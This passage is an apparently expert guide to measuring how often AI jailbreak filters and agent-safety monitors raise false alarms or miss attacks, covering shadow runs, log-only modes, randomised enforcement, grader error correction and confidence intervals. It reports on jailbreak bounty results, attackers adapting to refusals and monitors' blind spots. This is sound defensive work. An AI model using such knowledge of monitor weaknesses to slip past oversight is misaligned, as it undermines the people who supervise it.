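The same guide recommends checking that the shadow system receives the expected volume of requests, which matters for a filter too. If an operator copies 20,000 requests and finds only 17,000 scores, the missing 3,000 may be long requests on which the filter timed out. Long texts tend to raise more false alarms, so leaving them out would probably make the measured false-positive rate too low.

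Very light sampling suits common events better than rare ones. CRS (2025), the project behind a free set of rules for web firewalls, announced a plugin for studying web traffic that can log as little as one request in a thousand on busy sites. A service with 1,000,000 requests a day would log 1,000 of them, and at an FPR of 0.05% those logs would contain an average of one false alarm every two days. If the filter is light enough to run on all traffic, it is better to score every request and store full records only for the flagged ones and a small random share of the rest.

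### The Claude figures compared

Anthropic tested the next generation of its filters in a shadow deployment on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The test also gave an estimate of how much compute the system would need, because it showed that the first filter would pass about 5.5% of traffic to a second one that uses more compute.

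Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries", an 87% drop from the original system. The paper gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on all queries, including harmful ones, so the summary errs on the side of overstating how often harmless queries are refused.

The 87% is much harder to defend because it comes from comparing 0.05% with 0.38%, two figures that differ in both measure and unit. The older filters also covered only chemical weapons, guarded a different model and scored a sample from one chat service. Anthropic had set their thresholds by a different rule too, choosing those that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under several limits, one of which allowed an increase of 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat queries. A stricter limit would have produced a lower figure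 from the same filters, but they would have caught fewer jailbreaks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* has a better comparison because it gives production refusal rates for four systems, including Anthropic's implementation of the previous generation. The exchange classifier in the second row reads the model's answer together with the user's prompt.

| System | Guarded model | Target on WildChat | Refusal rate in production |
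|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, with separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 0.1% for the second filter alone | 0.036% |
| Production-grade system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None stated | 0.050% |

The final system's rate is about a third lower than 0.073%, but it is not the lowest of the four. The final system would refuse about 500 queries in a million, while the two-stage cascade would refuse 360. The reasons to prefer the final system are that it needs about an eighth of the cascade's computing power and that testers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt.

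These rates don't come from a controlled comparison either, because the systems guarded different models, presumably at different times. According to an appendix to the paper, the production rates come from the first week after each deployment, but according to the main text, the final system's 0.05% comes from a month in shadow. If the earlier systems were refusing queries during their first week, their rates include retries from people who had been refused, which a shadow run wouldn't have. Running all four filters in shadow on the same requests would show which one flags the fewest.

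The table allows a rare comparison between a public dataset and live traffic. Anthropic set the thresholds of the last-generation system and the exchange classifier so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In production they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of traffic, so WildChat overstated their live rates by factors of 1.4 and 2.6. The two-stage cascade can refuse only what its second filter flags, so its rate on WildChat was at most 0.1%. Its live rate was 0.036%.

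For these filters, WildChat gave false-positive rates of the right order of magnitude but higher than those in production, perhaps because some of its users were seeking harmful material. It was less useful for comparing filters. Two systems with identical rates on WildChat differed by a factor of nearly two in production, though they guarded different models, which may explain some of the gap. In other fields, the live rate may be higher than the WildChat rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic, so a service for chemists could easily exceed its WildChat target.

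### Log-only and warn-only modes

In log-only mode, the operator installs the filter in its final position but sets its action to "log", so the filter records its verdict on each request and lets the request continue. Unlike an asynchronous shadow run, this tests the complete installation, including the delay it adds, so users may wait slightly longer for each answer.

Web firewalls have for years offered a mode that logs suspicious requests without blocking them, and their makers have extended it to language models. Cloudflare, a website-protection company, scores prompts from 1 to 99, where a low score means a likely injection. Its *Prompt injection detection* recommends starting with a rule that logs every prompt scoring below, say, 40. The operator reviews the logged prompts, then lowers the limit to perhaps 25 if many are legitimate, or raises it to perhaps 50 if the rule is missing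 attacks. Once satisfied, the operator changes the rule's action to "block".

A log of all prompts scoring below 40 is enough to calculate the flag rate at a limit of 25, but not at 50, because it leaves out prompts scoring between 40 and 50, so it makes sense to log at the highest limit under consideration. Attacks that score above the logging limit are also missing from the log, and the operator has to learn of them in some other way.

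Amazon's filters for language models have a similar "detect" mode. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a filter set to its highest strength, which would block text even if it detected violence with low confidence. In detect mode, the operator sees the detection and its confidence in a trace, and can reduce the strength before the filter blocks any customer's answer. For agents, AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that only returns scores between 0 and 1. The application can call it at any step of the agent's work, and the application's own code determines whether to block the content, remove personal data or show a warning.

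Log-only mode can inflate match counts when several rules are active. AWS warns that its web firewall generally records more matches in "count" mode than it would in production. A blocking rule ends the evaluation of a request, but a counting rule lets the request continue to later rules, which may also match it. Adding up the matches of all the rules would count some requests more than once. Counting the requests that matched at least one rule avoids this.

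Conversations can inflate the count in a similar way. A filter that rechecks the whole history with each new message may flag the third message and then each of the next seven. The log then contains eight flags, although a block might have ended the conversation after the first. Recording the first flag in each conversation separately distinguishes it from later repeats.

A warn-only mode is a middle option between logging and blocking. The user may see a notice with a button to continue, or an agent may receive a caution along with a suspicious tool result, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Cloudflare offers a "managed challenge", which adds a check without refusing the request outright. Warnings provide some evidence about behaviour, such as how many people continue, but they also change it. Someone who clicks through a notice might have given up if the request had been refused.

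### Privacy and retention

All of these methods depend on what data the operator may keep. Some contracts forbid storing prompts at all, and others require deletion after a few weeks, so a replay can use only the conversations that remain. If law firms and hospitals are the customers who insist on deletion, the sample will lack the legal and medical questions that a filter may wrongly flag.

Shadow deployment is easier to run under such rules because the filter can score a request in memory and keep only the score, the time and a broad category. These records are enough to calculate a flag rate, but not to judge later whether a flag was correct or to run an improved filter on the same text. A common compromise is to keep the text of flagged requests for a short period and restrict who may read it.

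AWS lets operators redact fields in its firewall logs and filter the logs, while Cloudflare's payload logging shows the actual prompt next to its score during tuning. If an operator replaces the names and account numbers in a prompt with placeholders and later replays it, the filter may score it differently from the original. The operator can check for this by storing the original score before redacting and comparing it with the score of the redacted version.

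### What changes when the filter begins to block

Users don't react to the filter's flags in a shadow run because nothing is blocked. Under enforcement, they notice refusals, and many rephrase. Suppose they keep rephrasing until something passes, and the filter flags each new attempt with probability r. Each original false alarm then leads to 1/(1 − r) false alarms in total, on average. If r is one half, an FPR of 0.05% in shadow becomes almost 0.10% under enforcement, even though the filter and what users want are unchanged.

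Some users who are wrongly blocked leave or learn which words to avoid, so the recorded false-positive rate can fall even as the problem grows. For example, if nurses stop asking a medical assistant about overdoses because it always refuses, the log will no longer contain those false positives.

The difference is greater for agents because each step depends on the one before. Suppose a filter in shadow mode flags an agent's file upload. The upload goes ahead anyway, and the agent then emails a link to the file. The log contains a verdict on that email, but under enforcement there would have been no link to send. The agent might instead have tried another storage service, asked the user or abandoned the task. Developers can rerun the agent in a simulated environment from the point where the filter would have blocked it, which shows what the agent does next but not how its user responds.

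Attackers also learn from the refusals they see and change their behavior. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break its first-generation filters. According to its account, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the seventh. An automatic grader gave participants feedback, so they probably learned faster than a real attacker would.

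Repeated attempts of this kind raise the share of attacks in the traffic, which makes the flag rate a poorer estimate of the FPR. If the operator responds by tightening the threshold or retraining the filter, the FPR from the shadow run no longer applies.

### Enforcing for a random few

A small randomised trial can measure some of these reactions. The operator needs two groups that differ only in whether a flag has consequences.

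1. Assign each user at random to an enforced group, perhaps 1% of the total, or to a comparison group, and keep the assignment fixed.
2. Run the same filter at the same threshold on both groups.
3. Act on flags in the enforced group, and only log them in the comparison group.
4. Find the users in each group who received at least one flag, and compare what they did after the first one.

The first flag is a fair starting point because both groups have had the same experience until then, apart from any difference in delay. Later flags are not comparable because an earlier block may have changed what the user types.

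Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users and enforces the filter for 10,000 of them. If the filter flags 0.5% of users in a month, it will flag about 50 in the enforced group and 4,950 in the comparison group. Suppose 20 of the 50 (40%) stop using the service, compared with 990 of the 4,950 (20%). The blocks then drove away about 10 of the 50 people. Full enforcement would affect about 5,000 flagged users a month and drive away roughly 1,000, though an estimate from only 50 people is very uncertain. Comparing all 10,000 enforced users with everyone else would hide the effect, because ten extra departures are only 0.1% of the group.

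Random assignment has to be by user, or by organisation where colleagues share work. The *Sampling Mode* in the CRS firewall rule set instead draws a new random number for every request to apply the rules to a chosen percentage of traffic. At 1%, a user who is blocked and tries again has a 99% chance of bypassing the rules, so blocks would appear almost harmless. A user who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of having the rules applied at least once, which leaves few regular users for a clean comparison group. Bypassing the rules also switches off the firewall engine for that request, so there is no record of what the rules would have flagged.

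CRS designed sampling mode for cautious release, and it works well for that. An operator can start at 1%, increase to 5%, 20% and 50%, for example, and quickly return to 0% if there are too many alarms.

Trials are less useful for studying attackers. When the filter covers 1% of accounts, a blocked attacker can open another account, which will almost certainly land in the comparison group. Attackers therefore have little reason to develop a way around the filter, so the trial will underestimate how they adapt to full enforcement.

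A comparison group is also hard to justify when a missed attack could be very harmful, because the operator would knowingly let flagged requests through. The operator can instead randomise only the requests that score just above the threshold, where false alarms are likely to be most common, and block everything that scores higher. The results then apply only to those borderline requests.

Measurement has to continue after full release for the same reasons. AWS recommends trying its web firewall rules in a test environment, then in count mode on production traffic, before enforcing them. Once the rules start blocking requests, AWS advises setting an alarm for unexpected rises in blocked requests, being ready to return quickly to count mode, and monitoring the rules for at least two more weeks.

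## Deciding which alarms were false

A flag records only that a score passed a threshold. Someone has to judge whether the item was an attack, but blocking it removes much of the evidence. If a filter stops a request for a script that scans a network for open ports, nobody sees what the model would have answered or what the user would have done with it. Banks have the same problem with loans they refuse, because they never learn which applicants would have repaid.

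A shadow deployment lets the request through, but any harm would mostly happen outside the product, where the operator can't see it. The operator often can't see the user's intent either. A security consultant testing a client's network and a thief breaking into it could type the same sentence, and the thief could also claim to be a consultant.

Written policies don't settle every case either, as in the disagreement over whether "clean up my branches" permits a mass deletion. The image-sharing service Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how much of the content its users view breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that when experts re-examine the model's false positives, they find that most are borderline and few are plainly harmless.

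### A review procedure

A grader is the person or model that decides whether a flagged item was an attack. Graders need a written standard for what the filter should catch and how to treat failed attacks, quoted attacks and requests with no stated purpose. The standard should also specify how much of the surrounding conversation graders read, since a command that looks alarming on its own may be routine in context.

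The measured rate can change just because graders apply the standard differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the share of Instagram views that contained adult nudity or sexual activity at 0.09–0.11%, up from 0.06–0.07%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow. An operator who revises the standard should have graders relabel some old items under the new version before comparing periods.

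Two graders should judge each item without seeing the filter's score or each other's verdict. If they know every item in the queue was flagged, they may start to assume the items are malicious, so it helps to mix in some unflagged ones. A third, more expert grader can settle disagreements.

Graders need an "unclear" category, because with only two labels they have to guess at doubtful cases. Datadog's engineers used two, according to Mola and colleagues, labelling each test conversation safe or unsafe. Suppose graders call 140 of 200 flagged items benign, 40 attacks and 20 unclear. The operator can then report that between 70% and 80% of the alarms were false, depending on how many of the unclear items were benign.

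Raw agreement between graders can look better than it is when most items belong to one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two graders give definite verdicts on 200 items. They both call 140 benign and 30 attacks, and they disagree on the other 30, with each grader calling 15 benign. They agree on 85% of items. But each calls 77.5% of items benign, so two graders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa is therefore only 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A low kappa usually means that the standard is vague or the items are hard, and reading the disputed items will often show which.

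### False alarms are easier to count than misses

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests and its filter flags 500. Graders review a random sample of the flagged requests and judge 75% of them benign, which implies about 375 false alarms, though the precision of that estimate depends on the sample size. The number of legitimate requests is unknown, but when attacks are rare, we can use total requests in its place to calculate the false-positive rate (FPR). Dividing 375 by 1,000,000 gives an FPR of 0.0375%. If 1,000 of the requests were attacks, excluding them would give the same rate after rounding.

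Meta uses the same shortcut for the content it removes from Facebook and Instagram. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimate that about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta removed less than 1% of all content, so by its estimate mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of everything people posted.

The miss rate is much harder to estimate because the missed attacks are among the 999,500 requests that the filter passed. The graders' verdicts imply that the filter caught about 125 attacks, so its detection rate was 71% if it missed 50 attacks and 11% if it missed 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 passed requests would contain an average of 0.05 missed attacks in the first case and 1 in the second, so a sample with no attacks could easily come from either.

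Grading errors also matter more in unflagged traffic. If a grader mislabels 0.1% of harmless requests as attacks, grading all the unflagged traffic would wrongly add about 1,000 attacks to the count. Dobi and colleagues likewise warn that for rare violations at Pinterest, the grader's false positives distort the measured rate more than its misses do.

### Verification bias and stratified sampling

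An operator who has verdicts only for flagged items can easily calculate a meaningless detection rate. In the example, all 125 known attacks were flagged, so the filter would appear to catch 100% of attacks. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. In medicine, it arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive, so they rarely discover the illnesses the first test missed.

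The same bias can distort the count of false alarms if graders don't finish the queue. Yi Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) describes how this can happen at YouTube. To remove bad content quickly, reviewers may start with the videos that a classifier scores highest, so the unreviewed videos tend to have low scores.

Suppose the 500 flags consist of 100 with very high scores, of which graders would call 35% benign, and 400 with lower scores, of which they would call 85% benign. If they review all 100 high-scoring flags but only 100 of the others, they will call 120 of 200 benign, or 60%. The correct figure is 75%. Dividing the items into bands by score, known as strata, and weighting each band by its true size removes the error:

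share of false alarms = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + Wₖpₖ.

Here W is the share of all flags that fall in a band, and p is the share of reviewed items in that band that graders call benign. In the example, the estimated benign share of all flags is 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 85% = 75%. The calculation assumes that reviewed and unreviewed items in the same band are alike. This assumption fails if, for example, attacks take longer to confirm than harmless items, so Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing.

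Stratified sampling is also the usual way to look for missed attacks. The operator samples more heavily from unflagged requests scoring just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. The table shows a hypothetical review of 1,000 of the 999,500 unflagged requests.

| Score band | Requests | Reviewed | Attacks found | Estimated attacks in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,500 | 300 | 9 | 45 |
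| Middle | 48,000 | 400 | 1 | 120 |
| Low | 950,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 165 missed attacks. With 125 caught, the detection rate would be 43%. Without the weights, finding ten attacks in 1,000 reviewed requests would give an estimate of nearly 10,000 misses. But the weighted estimate is very sensitive to single attacks. Most of it comes from one attack in the middle band, and one attack in the low band would have added more than 3,000.

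Pinterest's system sets each item's probability of selection based on how many people saw it and a model's risk score, then weights each sampled item by the inverse of that probability. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone. The risk score affects only which items are reviewed, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every item has some chance of selection. Attackers may learn to write items that score low, and Yi Liu recommends drawing 10% to 50% of the sample without regard to the score.

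### Correcting the grader's errors

Graders also make mistakes, and these cancel out only by chance. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language models that grade other models' answers, and the correction works equally well for graders of alarms.

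Let θ be the true share of benign items among the flags, b the share of benign items that the grader recognises, and h the share of harmful items that it recognises. The grader calls an item benign either correctly or because it has failed to recognise an attack, so

share called benign = θ × b + (1 − θ) × (1 − h).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (share called benign + h − 1) / (b + h − 1).

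If the grader correctly labels 90% of benign items and 80% of harmful ones, and labels 75% of the flags benign, then the true benign share of flags is θ = (0.75 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.70, or about 79%. About 393 of the 500 flags were therefore false alarms, rather than 375. The grader labelled about 39 of those 393 harmful and about 21 of the 107 real attacks benign, so its count of false alarms was about 18 too low. The correction raises the estimated FPR from 0.0375% to 0.0393%.

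The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates, which should be measured on flagged items that skilled humans have also judged. Harmless items that a filter has flagged tend to look like attacks, so they are harder to grade than ordinary harmless prompts. If an operator measured b on ordinary prompts, the grader could well recognise 99% of them, and the formula would then give 348 false alarms, which is further from 393 than the uncorrected 375. Dobi and colleagues likewise estimate their grader's error rates on a random subsample drawn in the same way as the main sample, because test items chosen for convenience would give the wrong rates.

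A weak grader makes the correction unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the uncertainty can increase sharply when the denominator, b + h − 1, is small. The denominator is 0.70 for the grader above, so an error of one percentage point in the share called benign moves the result by 1.4 points. For a grader that recognises 60% of benign and 50% of harmful items, the denominator is 0.10, and the same error moves the result by ten points. If b + h equals 1, the grader's verdicts carry no information and the formula can't be used because its denominator is zero.

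*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more extreme failure, in which a language-model grader checking agents that handled customers' transactions detected only about a fifth of the types of problem that humans had identified. When such a grader flags no problems, its verdicts don't even put an upper limit on the true rate, so someone has to collect human labels.

Sometimes the correction isn't worth applying. Pinterest normally publishes its uncorrected figures and applies the correction when the grader's own FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the grader's disagreement with human labels is large enough to look like a real trend.

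### Combining model labels with human ones

In prediction-powered inference, a model grades every flag and humans grade a small random sample of the same flags. The difference between their verdicts on that sample is then used to correct the model's overall estimate. The method treats the human labels as the truth, so it can't correct the humans' own mistakes.

Suppose the filter raises 15,000 flags in a month and the model labels 75% of them benign. Humans grade a random sample of 300 flags and label 78% benign, while the model labeled 74% of the same sample benign. The model's figure is four points too low on the sample, so adding four points to its figure for the month gives a corrected estimate of 79%.

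Trusting the model fully isn't always best, and a refined version of the method gives its labels an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = human share + λ × (model's share on all flags − model's share on the human-graded flags).

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased, and that a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. With a well-chosen λ, a useless grader therefore saves no work but doesn't make the estimate less precise. Using model labels with no correction is far riskier. In every application tested in the original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the confidence interval from uncorrected labels missed the true value.

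Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference both need human labels, and neither is always better. Lee and colleagues derived the condition under which a Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than using the same human labels for direct review. A grader that is equally good at recognising both kinds of item meets this condition only if it is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven language models they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, met the condition.

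The grader in the worked example doesn't meet it either. By their variance formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would need about 27% more human labels than direct review to reach the same precision. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ would need about 44% fewer, provided the model grades many more flags than the humans do. Prediction-powered inference does better because it also uses the share of benign items in the human sample, which the Rogan–Gladen correction discards.

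That extra information can bias the estimate when the human-graded items aren't drawn from the data under test. Lee and colleagues simulated a human-labelled set whose mix of labels differed from the mix in the data under test. Prediction-powered inference was biased, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate was not, because it takes only the grader's error rates from the labelled set. Prediction-powered inference is generally the better choice for an operator who can draw a fresh random sample of flags each month. If the operator has to reuse an old labelled set, Rogan–Gladen is safer, as long as the grader's error rates haven't changed. They may well change after a filter update, because the new version will flag different items.

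Human reviewers can also spend more of their time on the difficult cases. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) gives an item a higher chance of human review if the model is unsure about it, while keeping the confidence interval valid. In its experiments, which did not involve security filters, this method needed up to about 80% fewer labels than ordinary sampling. The savings would be smaller with a grader that is confidently wrong about attacks.

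### Ranking the likeliest false alarms

Reviewers who want to clear false alarms quickly or find examples for retraining need to know which flags to open first. Yan, Gao and colleagues studied this problem in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (October 2026), for monitors that read an agent's trajectory, the record of its actions and their results. In their four main tests, 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were on safe trajectories. The last two rows of the table come from a larger test on another benchmark.

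| Monitor | Benchmark | Alarms | Alarms on safe trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.5 (2B) | ATBench | 56 | 30 | 53.6% |
| Granite Guardian (2B) | ATBench | 76 | 44 | 57.9% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | TraceSafe | 269 | 122 | 45.4% |
| StepGuard (4B) | TraceSafe | 109 | 43 | 39.4% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | Agent-SafetyBench | 2,427 | 213 | 8.8% |
| Granite Guardian (2B) | Agent-SafetyBench | 1,627 | 425 | 26.1% |

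The figures of 39.4% to 57.9% are the shares of alarms that were false, although Yan and colleagues call them a "high false-positive rate". The FPR can't be calculated from the counts, because they leave out the safe trajectories that the monitors passed. The 239 false alarms in the first four rows would mean an FPR of 10% if the monitors had checked 2,390 safe trajectories, and 1% if they had checked 23,900. The share of alarms that are false also depends heavily on the data. For the 4B version of AgentDoG, it was 45.4% on one benchmark and 8.8% on another.

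The monitors' scores did little to help identify false alarms, because safe and unsafe trajectories were mixed together at every score level. Yan and colleagues therefore used positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on known examples of one class and unlabelled examples that may belong to either. Here the "positive" class is safe behaviour. For each monitor, they had 40 trajectories that were known to be safe and had raised no alarm, and a set of unlabelled alarms.

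The difficulty is that the known safe trajectories are ones the monitor had accepted, whereas false alarms are safe trajectories that it rejected. A simple classifier would learn to tell alarms from non-alarms and so repeat the monitor's mistakes. The method has three steps to counter this:

1. It shifts the known safe examples towards the boundary between non-alarms and alarms, and penalises the classifier less for giving a high safety score to an alarm that might be false.
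2. It trains three such classifiers from different starting points and teaches a single model to reproduce the ordering on which they broadly agree.
3. It adjusts that ordering by comparing each alarm with groups of similar trajectories.

Reviewers then work down the list from the alarm that looks safest. If they open 5% of the 510 alarms in the main tests, or 27, they find an average of 22.67 false ones. If the list is sorted by the monitors' own scores instead, they find 12, about the same as in a random order. They find 17 with the best existing positive-unlabelled method and 18 with a small language model that judges each alarm afresh. The relative advantage shrinks further down the list, where the first 104 alarms include 65 false ones, compared with 50 using the monitors' scores.

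On Agent-SafetyBench, 94 of the roughly 200 alarms in the top 5% of the ranking were false, compared with 34 using the monitors' scores. More than half were genuine, so automatically dismissing the top 5% would have let unsafe behaviour through. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only to set the order of human review.

Operators also can't use a ranked queue directly to estimate what share of alarms are false. In the main tests, 84% of the first 27 alarms were false, compared with 47% of all 510. An operator who wants both a quick clean-up and a reliable rate needs a separate random sample to estimate the rate.

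### Appeals and complaints

Users who object to a block give the operator free labels. The largest published figures are for account bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans from January to June 2026. About 3.5% of banned users appealed, assuming one appeal each, and about 10.6% of appeals succeeded.

Overturned bans make up 0.37% of all bans. This probably understates the error rate, because most wrongly banned people may never have appealed. If the 10.6% success rate among appeals applied to all bans, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That is probably too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The figures are therefore compatible with error rates from 0.37% to 10.6%, a range that spans a factor of nearly 30.

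Successful appeals are an imperfect measure of filter errors. Anthropic bans accounts for repeatedly violating its usage policy, but also for breaching its terms of service or signing up from an unsupported location. An appeal can succeed because the first decision was wrong, or because the reviewer was lenient or believed a false story.

Trends in the success rate of appeals are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reported 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans for the second half of 2024, a success rate of about 4%. The rise to 10.6% could mean that mistaken bans became more common, that reviewers became more lenient, or that people with weak cases stopped appealing.

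Complaints about a single blocked request are likely to be even less representative. Rephrasing the request usually takes less effort than filling in a form, and some users don't know that a filter was responsible. When a filter silently drops a tool result, the agent may do a worse job, and nobody complains about the filter. But attackers have a good reason to complain if doing so can restore their access.

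Complaints help graders find kinds of false alarm that the test sets missed. If three pharmacists report blocked questions about dosage, graders can search the flagged items for similar ones and count them. A sudden rise in complaints after an update is also a good reason to review a new random sample of flags.

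## How much traffic a reliable estimate needs

Even when graders judge every flag correctly, the number of false alarms depends partly on chance. A filter with a constant false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.05% might flag five requests in one batch of 10,000 legitimate requests, two in the next and nine in a third.

In the usual model, the filter flags each of n legitimate items independently with the same probability p. The number of false alarms then follows a binomial distribution with mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). When p is small, the standard deviation is close to √(np), the square root of the expected number of false alarms. An FPR estimated from 100 false alarms therefore has a standard error of about 10% of its value, whether those alarms came from 10,000 items or 1,000,000. With four false alarms, the standard error is about 50% of the estimate.

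### Intervals for rare false alarms

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook version takes the measured rate p̂ and extends 1.96 standard errors to each side:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for tests of language models with many independent questions, but it works badly when events are few. If a filter raises no false alarms, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the FPR is known to be exactly zero. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the interval's coverage is erratic even in many cases that textbooks call safe. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that such error bars are usually far too narrow on small language-model benchmarks,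 though adequate with thousands of examples. Thousands may still be too few for a good filter, because 5,000 benign items at an FPR of 0.05% produce an average of only 2.5 false alarms.

The Wilson interval avoids the zero-width problem. It contains every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate. Writing z for 1.96, its limits are

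(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the rate that would produce the observed count or fewer 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate that would produce the observed count or more 2.5% of the time. The interval captures the true rate at least 95% of the time but tends to be wider than necessary. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives formulas for the extra width and the larger sample needed to offset it.

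| Events | Items | Measured rate | Textbook interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.04% | −0.02% to 0.10% | 0.01% to 0.15% | 0.005% to 0.14% |
| 40 | 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.28% to 0.52% | 0.29% to 0.54% | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| 9 | 52 | 17.3% | 7.0% to 27.6% | 9.4% to 29.7% | 8.2% to 30.3% |

For an FPR below 1%, the choice of interval depends mainly on the number of false alarms. With 40 or more, the textbook, Wilson and exact methods give similar answers. With fewer than about ten, the textbook formula is unreliable, but the Wilson and exact upper limits are still nearly the same. The Wilson lower limit tends to be too high with only one or two false alarms, so the exact interval is better for showing that a rate is above some value.

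If a filter raises no false alarms in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate p is about 3/n, the value at which the chance of seeing no flags, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for medical trials of more than 30 patients in which nobody suffered a given side effect, but cautions that seeing no events does not prove that a treatment is free of the effect. Other confidence levels use a different numerator, such as about 4.6 for 99%, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that this flexibility can be useful in small early trials.

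Fokou's default configuration blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%. The table gives 7.1% because its two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance that the upper limit is too low, while the rule of three allows 5%. Under either method, a filter that blocks one legitimate action in 20 could also have blocked none of these 50.

### Misses are harder to pin down

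The last two rows of the table come from Anthropic's test of auto mode. The company reports an FPR of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, or about 40 false alarms, and a miss rate of 17% on 52 dangerous actions. Anthropic doesn't give the number of misses, but nine would be 17.3%. The FPR is probably between 0.29% and 0.54%, but the miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic explains that the set is small because it includes only dangerous actions that Claude attempted in real sessions and that someone captured and labeled. Synthetic attacks are easier to collect. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, with an interval of 4.4% to 7.3%. This estimate is much more precise than the one for real actions, but it applies to a different kind of attack. The two intervals do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 5.7% and the 17%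 for real actions.

The evidence on jailbreak filters is similarly uneven. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a flag rate of 0.05% over a month of traffic but doesn't give the number of queries. If there were only 1,000,000, the interval would be about 0.046% to 0.055%. The evidence on detection is limited to a handful of successful attacks. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation and one in 198,000 against the final system. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it draws sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

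The discovery rate per attempt is almost four times lower for the final system. But if both systems were equally vulnerable and the 14 discoveries had fallen at random among the attempts, the final system would still have had at most one about 15% of the time. The discovery rates alone are therefore weak evidence of improvement, though the paper has other evidence, such as the fact that no attack got detailed answers to all eight questions.

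Developers usually know a filter's false-positive rate far more precisely than its detection rate, because they have many legitimate items to test it on but few real attacks. Even so, they often publish the two rates side by side as if they were equally reliable.

### Planning the sample size

A developer can estimate in advance how many legitimate items to sample by dividing the number of false alarms needed by a rough guess at the FPR. Estimating a small rate to within 20% takes about 96 false alarms, since 1.96/√96 is 0.2, and estimating it to within 50% takes about 15.

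| FPR | Items needed to show that the rate is lower, if there are no false alarms | Items needed to estimate it to within 50% | Items needed to estimate it to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,500 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 31,000 | 190,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 150,000 | 960,000 |

A good filter can easily fail a test that uses the small sample sizes in the second column. Suppose a developer wants to show that a filter's FPR is below 0.1%, and the true rate is 0.05%. The filter has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 items without a false alarm. If the developer instead tests about 19,400 items and allows up to 12 false alarms, the filter has about an 82% chance of passing. A filter with an FPR of 0.1% would still pass only 5% of the time.

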